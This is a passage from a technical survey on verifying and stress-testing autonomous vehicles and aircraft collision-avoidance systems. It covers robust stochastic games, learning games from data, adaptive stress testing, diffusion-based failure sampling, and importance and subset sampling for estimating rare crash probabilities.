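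In the zero-sum case, nature and the hostile driver both act to maximize the car's risk, so the method treats them as one player. This gives an ordinary two-player game whose value is the lowest risk the car can guarantee for every set of probabilities in the intervals. The paper also proves that this value is the same whether nature moves before or after the players, so nature's problem has to be solved only once per step, not again for every policy.

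The proof covers only the transitions in the model. Each transition must either be impossible or have a probability interval whose lower end is above zero. An engineer who is unsure whether a driver might ever reverse on a slip road has to include that transition with a tiny lower end, because leaving it out assumes that it never happens. Nature also picks the probabilities independently for each state and pair of actions, so if the real unknown is one wet road surface that affects every state alike, the result will be more cautious than necessary.

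*Polytopal Stochastic Games* (Castro and D'Argenio, 2025) allows constraints that link several probabilities within one transition. In its example, one robot tries to cross a field while another tries to intercept it, and both may slide on sloping or muddy ground. Linear inequalities can express that sliding downhill is more likely than sliding uphill, which a separate interval for each probability can't. The robots take turns, so neither needs to randomise. The engineer can also resolve the uncertainty in a player's favour instead of against it, and *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* computes both cases for an intrusion-detection model, which gives a range for the answer.

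### Why separate goals are harder

When the driver also wants a safe merge, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* treats nature as a third player that tries to minimise the total payoff of the car and the driver, rather than putting it on the driver's side. It looks for a robust equilibrium, a set of policies where neither the car nor the driver would gain by changing its own policy under any probabilities in the intervals.

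An equilibrium of the three-player game may fail this test, because nature picks the probabilities that are worst for the pair, while the driver may gain most from switching under different ones. So the method has to check each candidate equilibrium separately. It computes the most each player could gain by deviating under any probabilities in the intervals, and discards the candidate if any player's gain exceeds a tolerance ε.

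Sometimes no strategy remains an equilibrium across the whole range of possible probabilities, so an exact robust equilibrium doesn't exist, even though each single choice of probabilities has an equilibrium. Suppose a driver can aim for either of two gaps, and merges successfully with a probability between 0.90 and 0.96 in the front gap and between 0.92 and 0.95 in the rear one. If the driver always picks the front gap, the rear one would be better when the true values are 0.90 and 0.95, and if the driver always picks the rear gap, the front one would be better when they are 0.96 and 0.92. Choosing between the gaps at random doesn't help, because whenever the values differ, the driver would do better by always picking the gap with the higher probability.

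An approximate robust equilibrium does exist here. A driver who picks the front gap 44% of the time can never gain more than about 2.2 percentage points by switching, so the policy is a robust equilibrium for any ε above 0.022. With a smaller ε, the algorithm ends without an answer. A zero-sum analysis of the same merge always produces a number, though it may be a poor one.

Even checking whether a given set of policies, one for each agent, forms a Nash equilibrium can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) proves that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case.

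Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium, but the best known method for checking it needs fewer computing resources. It requires sensible behaviour from every state, including those the players never expect to reach, and Rajasekaran and Vardi show that a computer can check it using a polynomial amount of memory. It also suits traffic better, because a Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat, such as a driver's threat to ram any car that fails to yield.

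### How large a game can a computer solve?

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* added the interval method to PRISM-games and ran it on standard test models, using a computer with an Apple M1 processor and 16 GB of memory. The known probabilities became intervals by adding a small margin on each side, usually 0.01. The robots in these models have to reach their goals on a grid, and the other models describe communication networks:

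| Model | Goals | States | Time, known probabilities | Time, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot coordination | Opposed | 20,450 | 16 s | 32 s |
| User-centric network | Opposed | 104,897 | 3,526 s | 3,729 s |
| Aloha network | Opposed | Over 2 million | 4,670 s | 4,261 s |
| Robot coordination | Separate | 20,450 | 9 s | 2,896 s |
| Medium access | Separate | 33,886 | 1,148 s | 6,109 s |
| Aloha with a deadline | Separate | 413,035 | 4 s | 3,306 s |

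With opposed goals, using intervals at most doubled the running time, and in the Aloha model it reduced the time because the values settled in fewer rounds. With separate goals, the robot model took over 300 times longer and the Aloha model over 800 times longer.

The number of states does not reliably predict how hard a model is to check. Players in the Aloha models have on average barely more than one action per state, so they almost never have a choice. In the user-centric network, each side has about two actions per state, and the model took nearly as long to check with a twentieth of the states. A crossing divided into 100,000 tiles, as sketched earlier for a pedestrian, would be about the size of that network. A model of that size can be checked if the pedestrian is hostile and has few options, but adding a second pedestrian would make it too large.

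Small uncertainties also add up over a long route. In a version where both robots had to reach their goals without crashing, an uncertainty margin of 0.01 reduced the sum of their success probabilities from 1.55 to 1.50 on the smallest grid and from 0.49 to 0.40 on the largest.

A margin that wide also rules out any claim about rare failures. If an engineer estimates the probability of moving from some state to a collision at one in a million, give or take 0.01, the worst-case value is just above 1 in 100. The model checker can compute with arbitrarily small probabilities, but engineers need data to justify them. By the 3/n rule, lowering the upper bound to one in a million takes about three million visits to that state without a collision.

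### Learning the game from data

He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, ask how much data it takes to learn an unknown game well enough to solve it. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Their algorithm plays the game repeatedly, counts where each pair of actions leads, and builds a confidence region around the estimated probabilities. It chooses its next moves to reach the pairs it has tried least, assuming the least helpful probabilities in the region. Once the remaining uncertainty is small enough, it solves the robust game.

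With probability at least 1−δ, the result is either a pair of policies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, or a correct statement that no exact equilibrium with fixed, memoryless policies exists. When an exact equilibrium exists, the total payoff is also within ε of the best one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of trajectories needed for a game with a fixed horizon is at most of the order of

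R² H⁴ |S|² |A| / (p ε²)

Here R is the largest reward per step, H the number of steps, |S| the number of states, and |A| the number of joint actions. The p in the denominator is the highest probability with which the players, acting together, can reach the combination of state and joint action that is hardest to reach.

The proof also gives a condition on the number of visits n to each combination:

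(2/n) × ln[ (2^|S| − 2) |S| |A| n(n+1) / (δ/2) ] ≤ [ ε / (2RH²) ]²

Suppose a very coarse model of a merge has 100 states, four joint actions and ten steps, with R = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The condition then requires about 100 billion visits to each of the 400 combinations of state and joint action, which would take 1.3 million years of driving at one step per second. A simulator running a million steps per second would finish in about 16 months, but the result would apply only to the simulated drivers. Reducing ε to one in a million raises the requirement to about 10¹⁹ visits per combination.

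By comparison, 300 trials without a failure are enough to bound the failure probability of one fixed car among one fixed population at 1%. Learning the game takes so many more trials because the guarantee has to cover every policy either player might switch to. The proof also accounts for errors adding up over successive steps, as they can with an imperfect agent model.

He and Parker tested the algorithm on six small games, mostly with ε = 0.1:

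| Game | What makes it difficult | Trajectories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-or-Run | No policy is quite optimal | 13 million | Near-optimal policy |
| Traffic Merge | Coordination over several steps | 31 million | Correct value |
| Mixed NE | The equilibrium needs random choices | 43 million | Within 0.004 |
| Safe vs. Risky | One action depends more on the unknown probabilities | 59 million | Within 0.002 |
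| Cyclic Preferences | No exact equilibrium exists | About 80 million | Correctly reported none |
| Delayed Coordination | Some states are hard to reach | 184 million | Within 0.002 |

The algorithm recovered the right answer in every game that has one. But in this version of Traffic Merge, a player can reach its target within five steps with probability 1, so the test provides little evidence of how well the algorithm estimates a small risk. In a separate series of tests, the amount of data required grew with the number of steps to the power 3.94, almost exactly as the formula predicts, so doubling the number of steps takes about 15 times as much data.

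Much of the effort can go into a single rare situation. In a run of Delayed Coordination with a looser tolerance, one combination of state and actions was hardly ever sampled for a long time. The learned policies were worthless for about the first third of the run and reached the best equilibrium only near the end. The same game took 17 times as many trajectories when players explored at random instead of following the algorithm's exploration rule.

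Road traffic doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. The learner controls both players, so it can try any combination of actions as often as needed, but engineers can't make other drivers cut in 100 billion times. According to He and Parker, players who act independently would require a different method of exploration. The learner is also given each player's goal and the possible transitions in advance. The implementation sets a minimum probability of 1 in 100,000 for every possible transition, so it can't represent a one-in-a-million chance of a collision in a single step. The transition probabilities must also stay the same throughout the learning.

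### Do people behave as in an equilibrium?

An equilibrium figure such as the 0.002 at the merge holds only if real people act as the equilibrium predicts. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a real vehicle. They wanted to avoid the "freezing robot problem", in which pedestrians learn that a vehicle always yields and then keep it from making progress.

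The Sequential Chicken model divides the approach of a pedestrian and a vehicle into turns. On each turn, both choose to go slow or fast. They measure outcomes in seconds and treat a crash as equivalent to a delay of some fixed length. In equilibrium, each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither ever becomes certain to. The remaining chance that the vehicle won't yield gives pedestrians a reason to let it pass.

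Twenty-seven people each crossed 20 times in front of the vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s and carried an operator who could cut the power. The pedestrians had to take small steps so that they slowed down in proportion. Their probability of yielding rose along the predicted curve as the distance shrank, and the pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts.

In the best fit, however, a crash was only as bad as a three-second delay. Soni and Fox would expect a real collision to be equivalent to a delay of millions of seconds, and suggest that people were partly trying to protect their personal space. The pedestrians also knew the operator would stop the vehicle. After all three emergency stops, they said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

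The vehicle's controller used a crash cost of 100 seconds, but the curve that fits the pedestrians' behavior is based on a cost of three seconds for both sides. The pedestrians therefore behaved as they would in equilibrium with a vehicle that used the lower cost, which this one didn't. The model may still describe well how people yield, but the experiment doesn't show people and the vehicle settling into an equilibrium with each other.

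Evidence from human drivers is less favourable. In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked whether conventional game theory can model these encounters or if behavioural game theory, which allows for people's departures from ideal play, is needed. They found that the interactions did not match the Nash equilibrium.

For verification, measuring what drivers do is safer than deriving it from their presumed goals. Suppose recordings show that between 60% and 90% of drivers go when they meet the car at the merge. If the car always waits, its risk is at most 0.6 × 0.002 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.0092. This is about half the hostile figure, and calculating it requires no assumptions about what drivers want. But it is still more than four times the equilibrium figure, and it holds only if the share of drivers who go stays within that range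 once they have learned that this car always waits.

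## How are rare failures found, and what does an unsuccessful search show?

Proofs of this kind need a model that a computer can check completely, and few commercial driving systems have one. Falsification, the search for a violation, needs only a simulator that can run the software and measure how close each trajectory comes to a violation. Engineers usually treat this search as an optimisation problem.

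Let x stand for everything the search controls in one run, such as errors in the sensors, gusts of wind or the accelerations of other drivers. The simulator turns x into a trajectory f(x), and the safety margin ρ might be the smallest distance between the car and anyone else. The search then tries to

minimise ρ(f(x)) over x

and succeeds when the margin reaches zero. An optimiser tries many values of x, keeps those that came closest to a collision and varies them.

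Most systems will fail in some sufficiently hostile scenario. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. They therefore look for the most likely failure, the scenario with the highest probability among those that end in a violation. Corso and colleagues treat this as a separate task from finding any failure and from estimating how often failures occur. Which failure is most likely depends on the agent or noise model that assigns each scenario its probability, so a search that uses a faulty model can rank the wrong failures highest.

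### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues describe the search itself as a Markov decision process. An artificial adversary observes the simulation at each step, chooses the next disturbance and receives a reward. Over many runs it learns by trial and error which choices earn the most:

| Moment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step before the end | Logarithm of the disturbance's probability |
| The run ends in a failure | A fixed bonus, which may be zero |
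| The run ends without a failure | Minus the miss distance |

The reward uses a logarithm because probabilities multiply along a trajectory, while rewards add. Suppose the adversary can cause a collision either by one pedestrian movement with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or by three movements with a probability of 1 in 100 each. The penalty is 6.9 points for the first option and 13.8 for the second, so the adversary learns to prefer the first, which is a thousand times more likely. The miss distance guides the adversary before it has found any failure, because a run that ends 5 metres from a collision scores better than one that ends 50 metres away. If the penalty for missing is large enough, the adversary first learns to cause a failure and then looks for a more likely one.

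Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that an adversary rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those actions and never reach a failure. They used an algorithm that returns to promising earlier states and explores from there. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the algorithm did not use the distance between car and pedestrian as a guide, yet it found failures that other reinforcement-learning methods missed.

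Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners that has since become an international standard. They had only a compiled version of the software, whose internal state they couldn't see. Their adversary therefore chose the seed of the simulator's random-number generator at each step, and replaying the same seeds reproduced the same encounter. The seeds determined how both pilots flew when they weren't following the system's advice, so the disturbances in this test were the actions of other agents.

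The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near collision in 18. In several of these, the aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to an advisory, and one pilot then began the recommended climb from below the other aircraft. These cases are useful to a designer because they expose a weakness in how the system handles delay. In others, the search had a pilot fly against the advisory and then comply, which the agent model allowed but pilots don't normally do.

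Lee and colleagues also developed a version for comparing two systems. It runs both on the same seeds, rewards a failure in one and penalises a failure in the other. After a software update, an engineer could use it to look for encounters in which the new software fails but the old software does not.

### Sampling many kinds of failure

An adversary that finds one effective way to cause a collision tends to keep using it. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) aim instead to sample from all failures in proportion to their probability. They train a diffusion model in stages to generate complete sequences of disturbances that come progressively closer to causing failure.

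In the first stage, the engineer runs perhaps 10,000 simulations with ordinary disturbances and records the safety margin of each. If half of them come within 20 metres of a collision, 20 metres becomes the first danger threshold. The model then learns to produce disturbances for any margin the engineer requests. The engineer requests margins between 0 and 20 metres, simulates the results and measures the actual margins. If half of the new runs come within 8 metres, the threshold drops to 8, and the model trains again on the more dangerous runs collected so far. The engineer repeats these steps until the threshold reaches zero. Delecki and colleagues used the most dangerous 50% of runs to set the threshold in most problems and 30% in the largest, an F-16 fighter with an automatic ground-avoidance system.

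To check the method, they needed to know what the real failures looked like, so they first collected 1,000 failures in each problem by plain simulation. "Coverage" is the share of these that have a generated failure close by:

| Problem | Method | Runs that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion sampling | 67% | 0.876 |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.031 |
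| F-16 | Diffusion sampling | 69% | 0.981 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.002 |

Stress testing made the lander miss its pad in nine runs out of ten, but these failures resembled only about 3% of the real ones. A high failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a search was thorough. It also doesn't measure how likely failure is in ordinary runs, where the lander misses its pad about once in 1.8 million. Estimating that probability from the search results requires correcting for how the search chose its samples.

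Diffusion sampling can miss failures too. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) trained one model for a car at a crossroads where a second car might arrive from any of four directions. Failures were much more common when the second car came from the north. These failures soon dominated the training data, and the model missed those from other directions. The team had to train a separate model for each direction, which they could do because they already knew there were four cases. The simpler cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a standard probability distribution to the worst runs, has a similar weakness. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it produced too few failures in two regions where they were common and too many in a region where they were rare.

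### A commercial truck and a car that cuts in

Until recently, researchers had tried these two methods mostly on simple driving rules. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied them to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. The errors grow with distance. For a car 50 metres ahead, their standard deviation is 2 metres along the road and a little over 20 centimetres sideways.

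Under these conditions, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40% of plain simulations. The commercial planner did not crash once in 2,000. By the 3/n rule, that bounds its collision probability in this scenario at about 1 in 670, provided the errors really follow the assumed distribution. Each search method trained on 1,000 runs, and Warner and colleagues then evaluated it on 300 more:

| Method | Runs | Collisions | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
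|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Stress testing found collisions with far less computation than diffusion sampling, but the errors that caused them were hundreds of orders of magnitude less likely. The collisions also resembled each other. Diffusion sampling found only nine collisions, but the errors behind them were about as likely as those in ordinary runs.

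Even these probabilities can be misleading, because the noise model draws each step's error independently. A single mechanical fault, such as a misaligned camera, can place a car half a metre too far left in every frame, but the model would assign a near-zero probability to such a long run of errors on the same side.

Warner and colleagues classify four of the nine collisions as unavoidable, because at some point the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s². They attribute the other five to the planner. But earlier action might have prevented some of the four, since a truck that brakes too late will also reach a point where no braking is enough. On average, the first warning sign, a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, came 2.24 seconds before impact, while the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact.

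The search controlled only the truck's sensor errors, not when or how sharply the other driver cut in, and no driver learned from what the truck did. The study shows that these methods can find failures in commercial software that plain simulation misses, but it doesn't test the software against adaptive agents.

### When the other agents take part

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extended stress testing to a whole sector of airspace. In each simulated episode, 30 aircraft flew along two crossing routes. Most followed a learned system that keeps aircraft apart by changing their speed, while up to five were adversaries. Every 12 seconds, each adversary could slow down, speed up or hold its speed. Once the nearest aircraft was within 10 nautical miles, the adversary's reward rose as the distance shrank, reaching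 its maximum below three nautical miles. The adversaries pooled their experience during training but acted separately.

| Adversaries | Aircraft in conflict per episode, learned adversaries | Same, random speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

With one or two adversaries, learned behaviour caused far more conflicts than random speed changes did, but with five it caused about as many. Some conflicts involved only aircraft that used the tested system, so an adversary's odd behaviour can bring two other aircraft into conflict. Learned adversaries caused more of these conflicts than random ones when there were two adversaries, but fewer when there were five. The reward doesn't account for how likely the adversaries' behaviour is, so the results don't show whether any real pilot would fly this way. The system also failed without adversaries.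 In a search over only the minimum and maximum speeds allowed in the sector, the worst combination put an average of 5.4 aircraft in conflict.

An engineer can also test without an adversary by letting several copies of the system interact. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case in which an autonomous car avoids a scripted vehicle, but collides with a second autonomous car that replaces it, with the starting points and destinations unchanged. Each autonomous car adjusts its path to the other's adjustments, which a scripted vehicle cannot do.

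EVITA tests driving software with an evolutionary algorithm that starts with random scenarios, then changes and recombines the starting positions, speeds, destinations and traffic lights. It favours scenarios in which cars often change their plans because of each other, rather than aiming directly at collisions. It also favours interactions that earlier scenarios did not produce, and scenarios with as few cars as possible. On Baidu's Apollo driving software, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, classified by the point, speed and angle of impact. DoppelTest, an earlier method that searches directly for violations, found 30 collisions of 4 types.

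No car in these scenarios is programmed to cause a crash, which makes the failures more credible. But every car runs the same software, so the tests omit human drivers, and EVITA doesn't simulate pedestrians. The cars respond to each other during a run but don't change their behavior between runs.

A third approach keeps the adversary but restricts it to near-normal behaviour. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, start with a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic and push a few selected cars towards a collision. The method balances two aims:

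minimise (distance from failure) + λ × KL(adversarial traffic ‖ normal traffic)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average natural logarithm of how many times more often a trajectory occurs in the adversarial traffic than in normal traffic. If KL is 3, a typical trajectory from the adversarial traffic is about 20 times more common in that traffic than in normal traffic. A larger λ keeps the cars closer to normal behaviour but produces fewer collisions.

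On scenes from the nuScenes dataset, the method caused a collision in 60.3% of runs, and vehicles left the road in 0.14%. With STRIVE, the strongest earlier method, the collision rate was 51.3% and the off-road rate was 3.31%. On nuPlan scenes, the method's collision rate was 78.6%, compared with 57.1% for the best alternative. Removing the term that keeps scenarios realistic by enforcing physical and traffic rules raised the collision rate from 51% to 88%, but vehicles left the road 14 times as often.

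The realism score in these tests compares statistics of motion, such as speeds, with those of real traffic. The score would barely change if a car with ordinary speed and acceleration pulled out at exactly the wrong moment every time, although this timing is what makes the behaviour so rare.

### Who caused the simulated crash?

A crash is evidence of a defect only if a better system would have avoided it. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) therefore uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to identify improper behaviour by the tested car and includes this in the adversary's reward. This steers the search toward crashes in which the car broke the rules.

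Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, apply a direct test. They record the adversary's motion in each crash, replace the tested car with a careful reference driver and run the encounter again. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute the crash to the tested system. Their main reference is a braking model from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. Their own generator, CARS, learns to put sustained pressure on the tested car from a position where a careful driver could still respond:

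| Generator | Crashes attributed to the tested system | Time steps with implausible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

More than 90% of STRIVE's crashes therefore revealed no defect by this standard, which an engineer would miss if they ranked generators by collisions alone.

The share of CARS crashes attributed, 79.7% with a Japanese reference model and 97.1% with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, depends on the choice of reference driver. All three references avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none of them avoided 2.2%. At roundabouts, the share under the main reference fell to 57.5%, partly because that reference can brake but cannot steer away. Xiao and colleagues tested one adversary at a time and did not include pedestrians or cyclists.

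Replaying the adversary's motion also brings back the problem with recorded traffic. Suppose an adversary always steers towards the tested car. If the reference driver slows down, the replayed adversary passes harmlessly in front, and the crash counts against the tested system. A live adversary would have turned towards the slower car and might have hit it anyway. Testers using this method can therefore blame the system for crashes that a careful driver would also have had. They can also excuse the system too readily if the car provoked the other driver, for instance by stopping for no reason a few seconds earlier.

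A crash found by a search counts towards the probability of a collision only if the other agent could behave that way. If the other car accelerates faster than any engine allows, the crash has probability zero and adds nothing. Drivers do occasionally swerve across the centre line, so a crash caused by one still counts, even though the software has no fault to repair.

### When the search finds nothing

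In 82 of the 100 ACAS X encounters, the search found no near collision. Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether none was possible or the algorithm failed to find one. More computing time would not necessarily show which.

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to a search that uses earlier results to choose each run and concentrates on whatever its score rewards. In an invented example, a car handles close cut-ins well, but its camera fails to recognise one kind of trailer, which causes a collision in 1 of every 500 cut-ins. A search that minimises distance could run 10,000 tests of ever closer cut-ins by ordinary cars and find no collisions, while 10,000 random runs would produce about 20. The search's failure to find a collision therefore gives no upper bound on the collision rate, whereas 10,000 random runs without a collision would give a bound of 3 in 10,000.

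A search can support a bound if the engineer knows what it has covered:

failure probability ≤ 1 − probability of the scenarios shown to be safe

Suppose two vehicles come no closer than 3 metres in a simulated cut-in with a gap of 20 metres, and the engineer can prove that changing the gap by 1 metre changes this closest distance by at most 1.5 metres. Then every cut-in with a gap between 18 and 22 metres is safe, if nothing else changes. If such intervals cover 99.99% of the cut-ins in the agent model, at most 1 in 10,000 of them ends in a collision.

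That works for one or two variables, but the disturbances in the F-16 problem consist of 1,200 numbers, six measurements at each of 200 steps. Dividing each number's range in half gives about 10³⁶¹ combinations. The limit on how fast the margin changes is also hard to prove when a tiny difference in inputs can make a planner brake instead of driving on.

The coverage figures that Delecki and colleagues report do not solve this problem, because they measure the share of known failures that the search rediscovers. To get the known failures for the lunar lander, they ran two billion plain simulations, which would take 520 days on one processor core. An engineer who can run that many simulations already has an estimate of the failure probability, and without them there is no list of failures to compare with.

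A search can also find no failures because it is too weak. Guo, Liu and colleagues retrained a driving policy on the failures they had found, and their search then found none in the scenes used for tuning. When they doubled the adversary's strength in those scenes, failures reappeared at a rate only 43% lower than before the retraining. In other scenes, the rate had fallen by 30% to 38%.

The simulator limits the result as well. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, warn that failures in a cheap simulator may not occur in the real system, and that scenarios which look safe there may still fail in reality. Their method spends a small number of expensive tests on correcting the cheap ones. For each scenario, it estimates the risk from similar scenarios as

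mean(predicted expensive result − β × cheap result) + β × mean(cheap result over more runs)

where β depends on how closely the two results vary together. If the cheap results predict nothing, β is zero and the estimate ignores them. The method then selects scenarios that are both risky and unlike those already tested, and it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. In one of its driving tests, the cheap simulator was a playback in which the car's decisions had no effect on what happened next, and the expensive one let those decisions change the scene.

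## How is the probability of a rare failure estimated and bounded in simulation?

The simplest way to estimate how often a system fails is to draw runs at random from the agent model and count the failures. If k of n runs fail, the estimate of the failure probability p is k/n, and its typical error as a fraction of p is

√((1−p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small

Here np is the expected number of failures, so an estimate accurate to about 10% requires about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs. Liu and colleagues tested the Autoware driving software in a simulated town, where about 3,500 laps took 936 hours on several cloud servers. At that pace, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

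Engineers can cut the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure by a factor of thousands if they simulate dangerous traffic more often than it occurs in reality and then correct for the difference. But the reduction can be much smaller if they also need a guaranteed upper bound on that probability.

### Weighting the dangerous runs

Importance sampling uses two probability distributions over runs. P(x) is the probability of run x under the agent model, and Q(x) is its probability under a "proposal" that favours danger. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

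p = Σ over failures of P(x) = Σ over failures of Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)]

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from Q, in which each failure counts as its weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and every other run counts as zero. The engineer adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as every failure possible under P is also possible under Q.

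Suppose another car cuts in sharply on 1 trip in 1,000, and the tested car fails in 1 in 1,000 of those cases and never otherwise. The failure probability is one in a million per trip. If the engineer puts a sharp cut-in into half of the simulated trips, each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 100 failures will occur in 200,000 runs, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.002/200,000, or one in a million. Plain simulation would need 500 times as many runs for the same accuracy.

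The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, but failure-finding algorithms can approximate the proposal. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) addresses failures that fall into separate groups, where a standard proposal wastes many samples on the improbable area between them. The method trains a normalizing flow, a neural network that reversibly maps a complicated distribution onto a simple bell-shaped one, and fits the proposal in the simpler space, where the groups are easier to cover.

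### How a few runs come to dominate

Of the factors that each time step contributes to a run's probability, the proposal alters only the other agents' choices, so everything else cancels in the weight. If the agents choose independently in each state, this leaves

w = Π over steps k and agents j of P(u_j(k) | s(k)) / Q(u_j(k) | s(k))

where u_j(k) is the action of agent j at step k, and s(k) is the state. The engineer doesn't need to know how the car makes decisions, so the method works on commercial software. The other agents can still react to the car, because their probabilities depend on the current state.

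The weights become unstable when each is a product of many factors. Suppose another car drives aggressively with probability 10% at each step, and the proposal raises this to 20%. An aggressive step then contributes a factor of 0.5, and any other step contributes 1.125. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.0625 per step and reaches about 430 after 100 steps. If those choices have no effect on whether the tested car fails, 10,000 weighted runs provide about as much information as 23 unweighted runs. With five such cars, the average squared weight is about 15 trillion.

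In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) describe the combination of rare events and many variables as a significant obstacle to making self-driving cars safe. They note in their 2022 preprint that this combination had limited most importance sampling to short scenes with few other road users.

A few runs with very large weights can account for most of the estimate. Suppose 10,000 runs produce 100 failures, of which 99 have a weight of 0.00001 and one has a weight of 0.1. The estimate is about 1 in 100,000, and 99% of it comes from a single run. Without that run, the estimate would have been about 1 in 10 million. An engineer should check how much of the total the largest weight contributes. Even if the share is small, the estimate may be wrong, because the runs with the largest weights may not have occurred yet.

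### Reaching a failure in stages

Subset simulation avoids weights by treating a rare failure as the last of several events, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 ordinary encounters, and the car comes within 20 metres of someone only in the 100 most dangerous. The probability of coming that close is then about 0.1.

The next batch should contain only encounters within 20 metres, in proportion to their probability under the agent model. The engineer starts from the 100 already found, makes small random changes to the other agents' behaviour, and runs the simulator again. If the closest distance now exceeds 20 metres, the engineer rejects the change. If the change makes the encounter less probable under the agent model, the engineer accepts it only with probability P(new)/P(old). After a rejection, the engineer counts the old encounter again.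 This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample a distribution by taking small random steps.

When the batch has grown back to 1,000, its closest 100 encounters set a new threshold, say 12 metres. If the next thresholds are 7, 4 and 1.5 metres, and the sixth level is a collision, then

p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

The first level takes 1,000 runs and each later one takes 900, for a total of 5,500. If all the samples were independent, the relative error would be √(6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 23%. Plain simulation would need over 18 million runs to match that error. The actual error of subset simulation is larger because each new encounter closely resembles the one before it.

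The method needs a measure of danger that changes gradually, because a record of crash or no crash gives it no intermediate levels. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the shortest time to collision during a run.

For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers on testing to 21 practitioners at a car maker. One, by Ji and colleagues, applies subset simulation to car-following. The practitioners said their own tests already used similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables were a key limitation. With hundreds of variables, a small random change to all of them at once is likely to undo whatever made an encounter dangerous.

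### Teaching simulated traffic when to be dangerous

A neural network that learns where failures are likely could be used to build a proposal, but almost all of its training data would come from uneventful driving. Each training step uses samples to estimate how to adjust the network's parameters. If only one sample in a million is relevant to safety, noise from the rest can drown out the useful signal. Liu and Feng prove in a preprint that, if informative and uninformative samples are equally noisy, the variance of this estimate is at least a million times higher than if training ignored the uninformative samples. The network also needs near misses, not just crashes, to learn which actions prevent a crash.

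The same shortage affects networks trained to predict failures. If there are a million safe cases for every failure, a network can be right 99.9999% of the time by always predicting "safe". *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests filling each training batch with equal numbers of failures and successes. This inflates the predicted failure probabilities, which does little harm if the network is only used to choose what to test.

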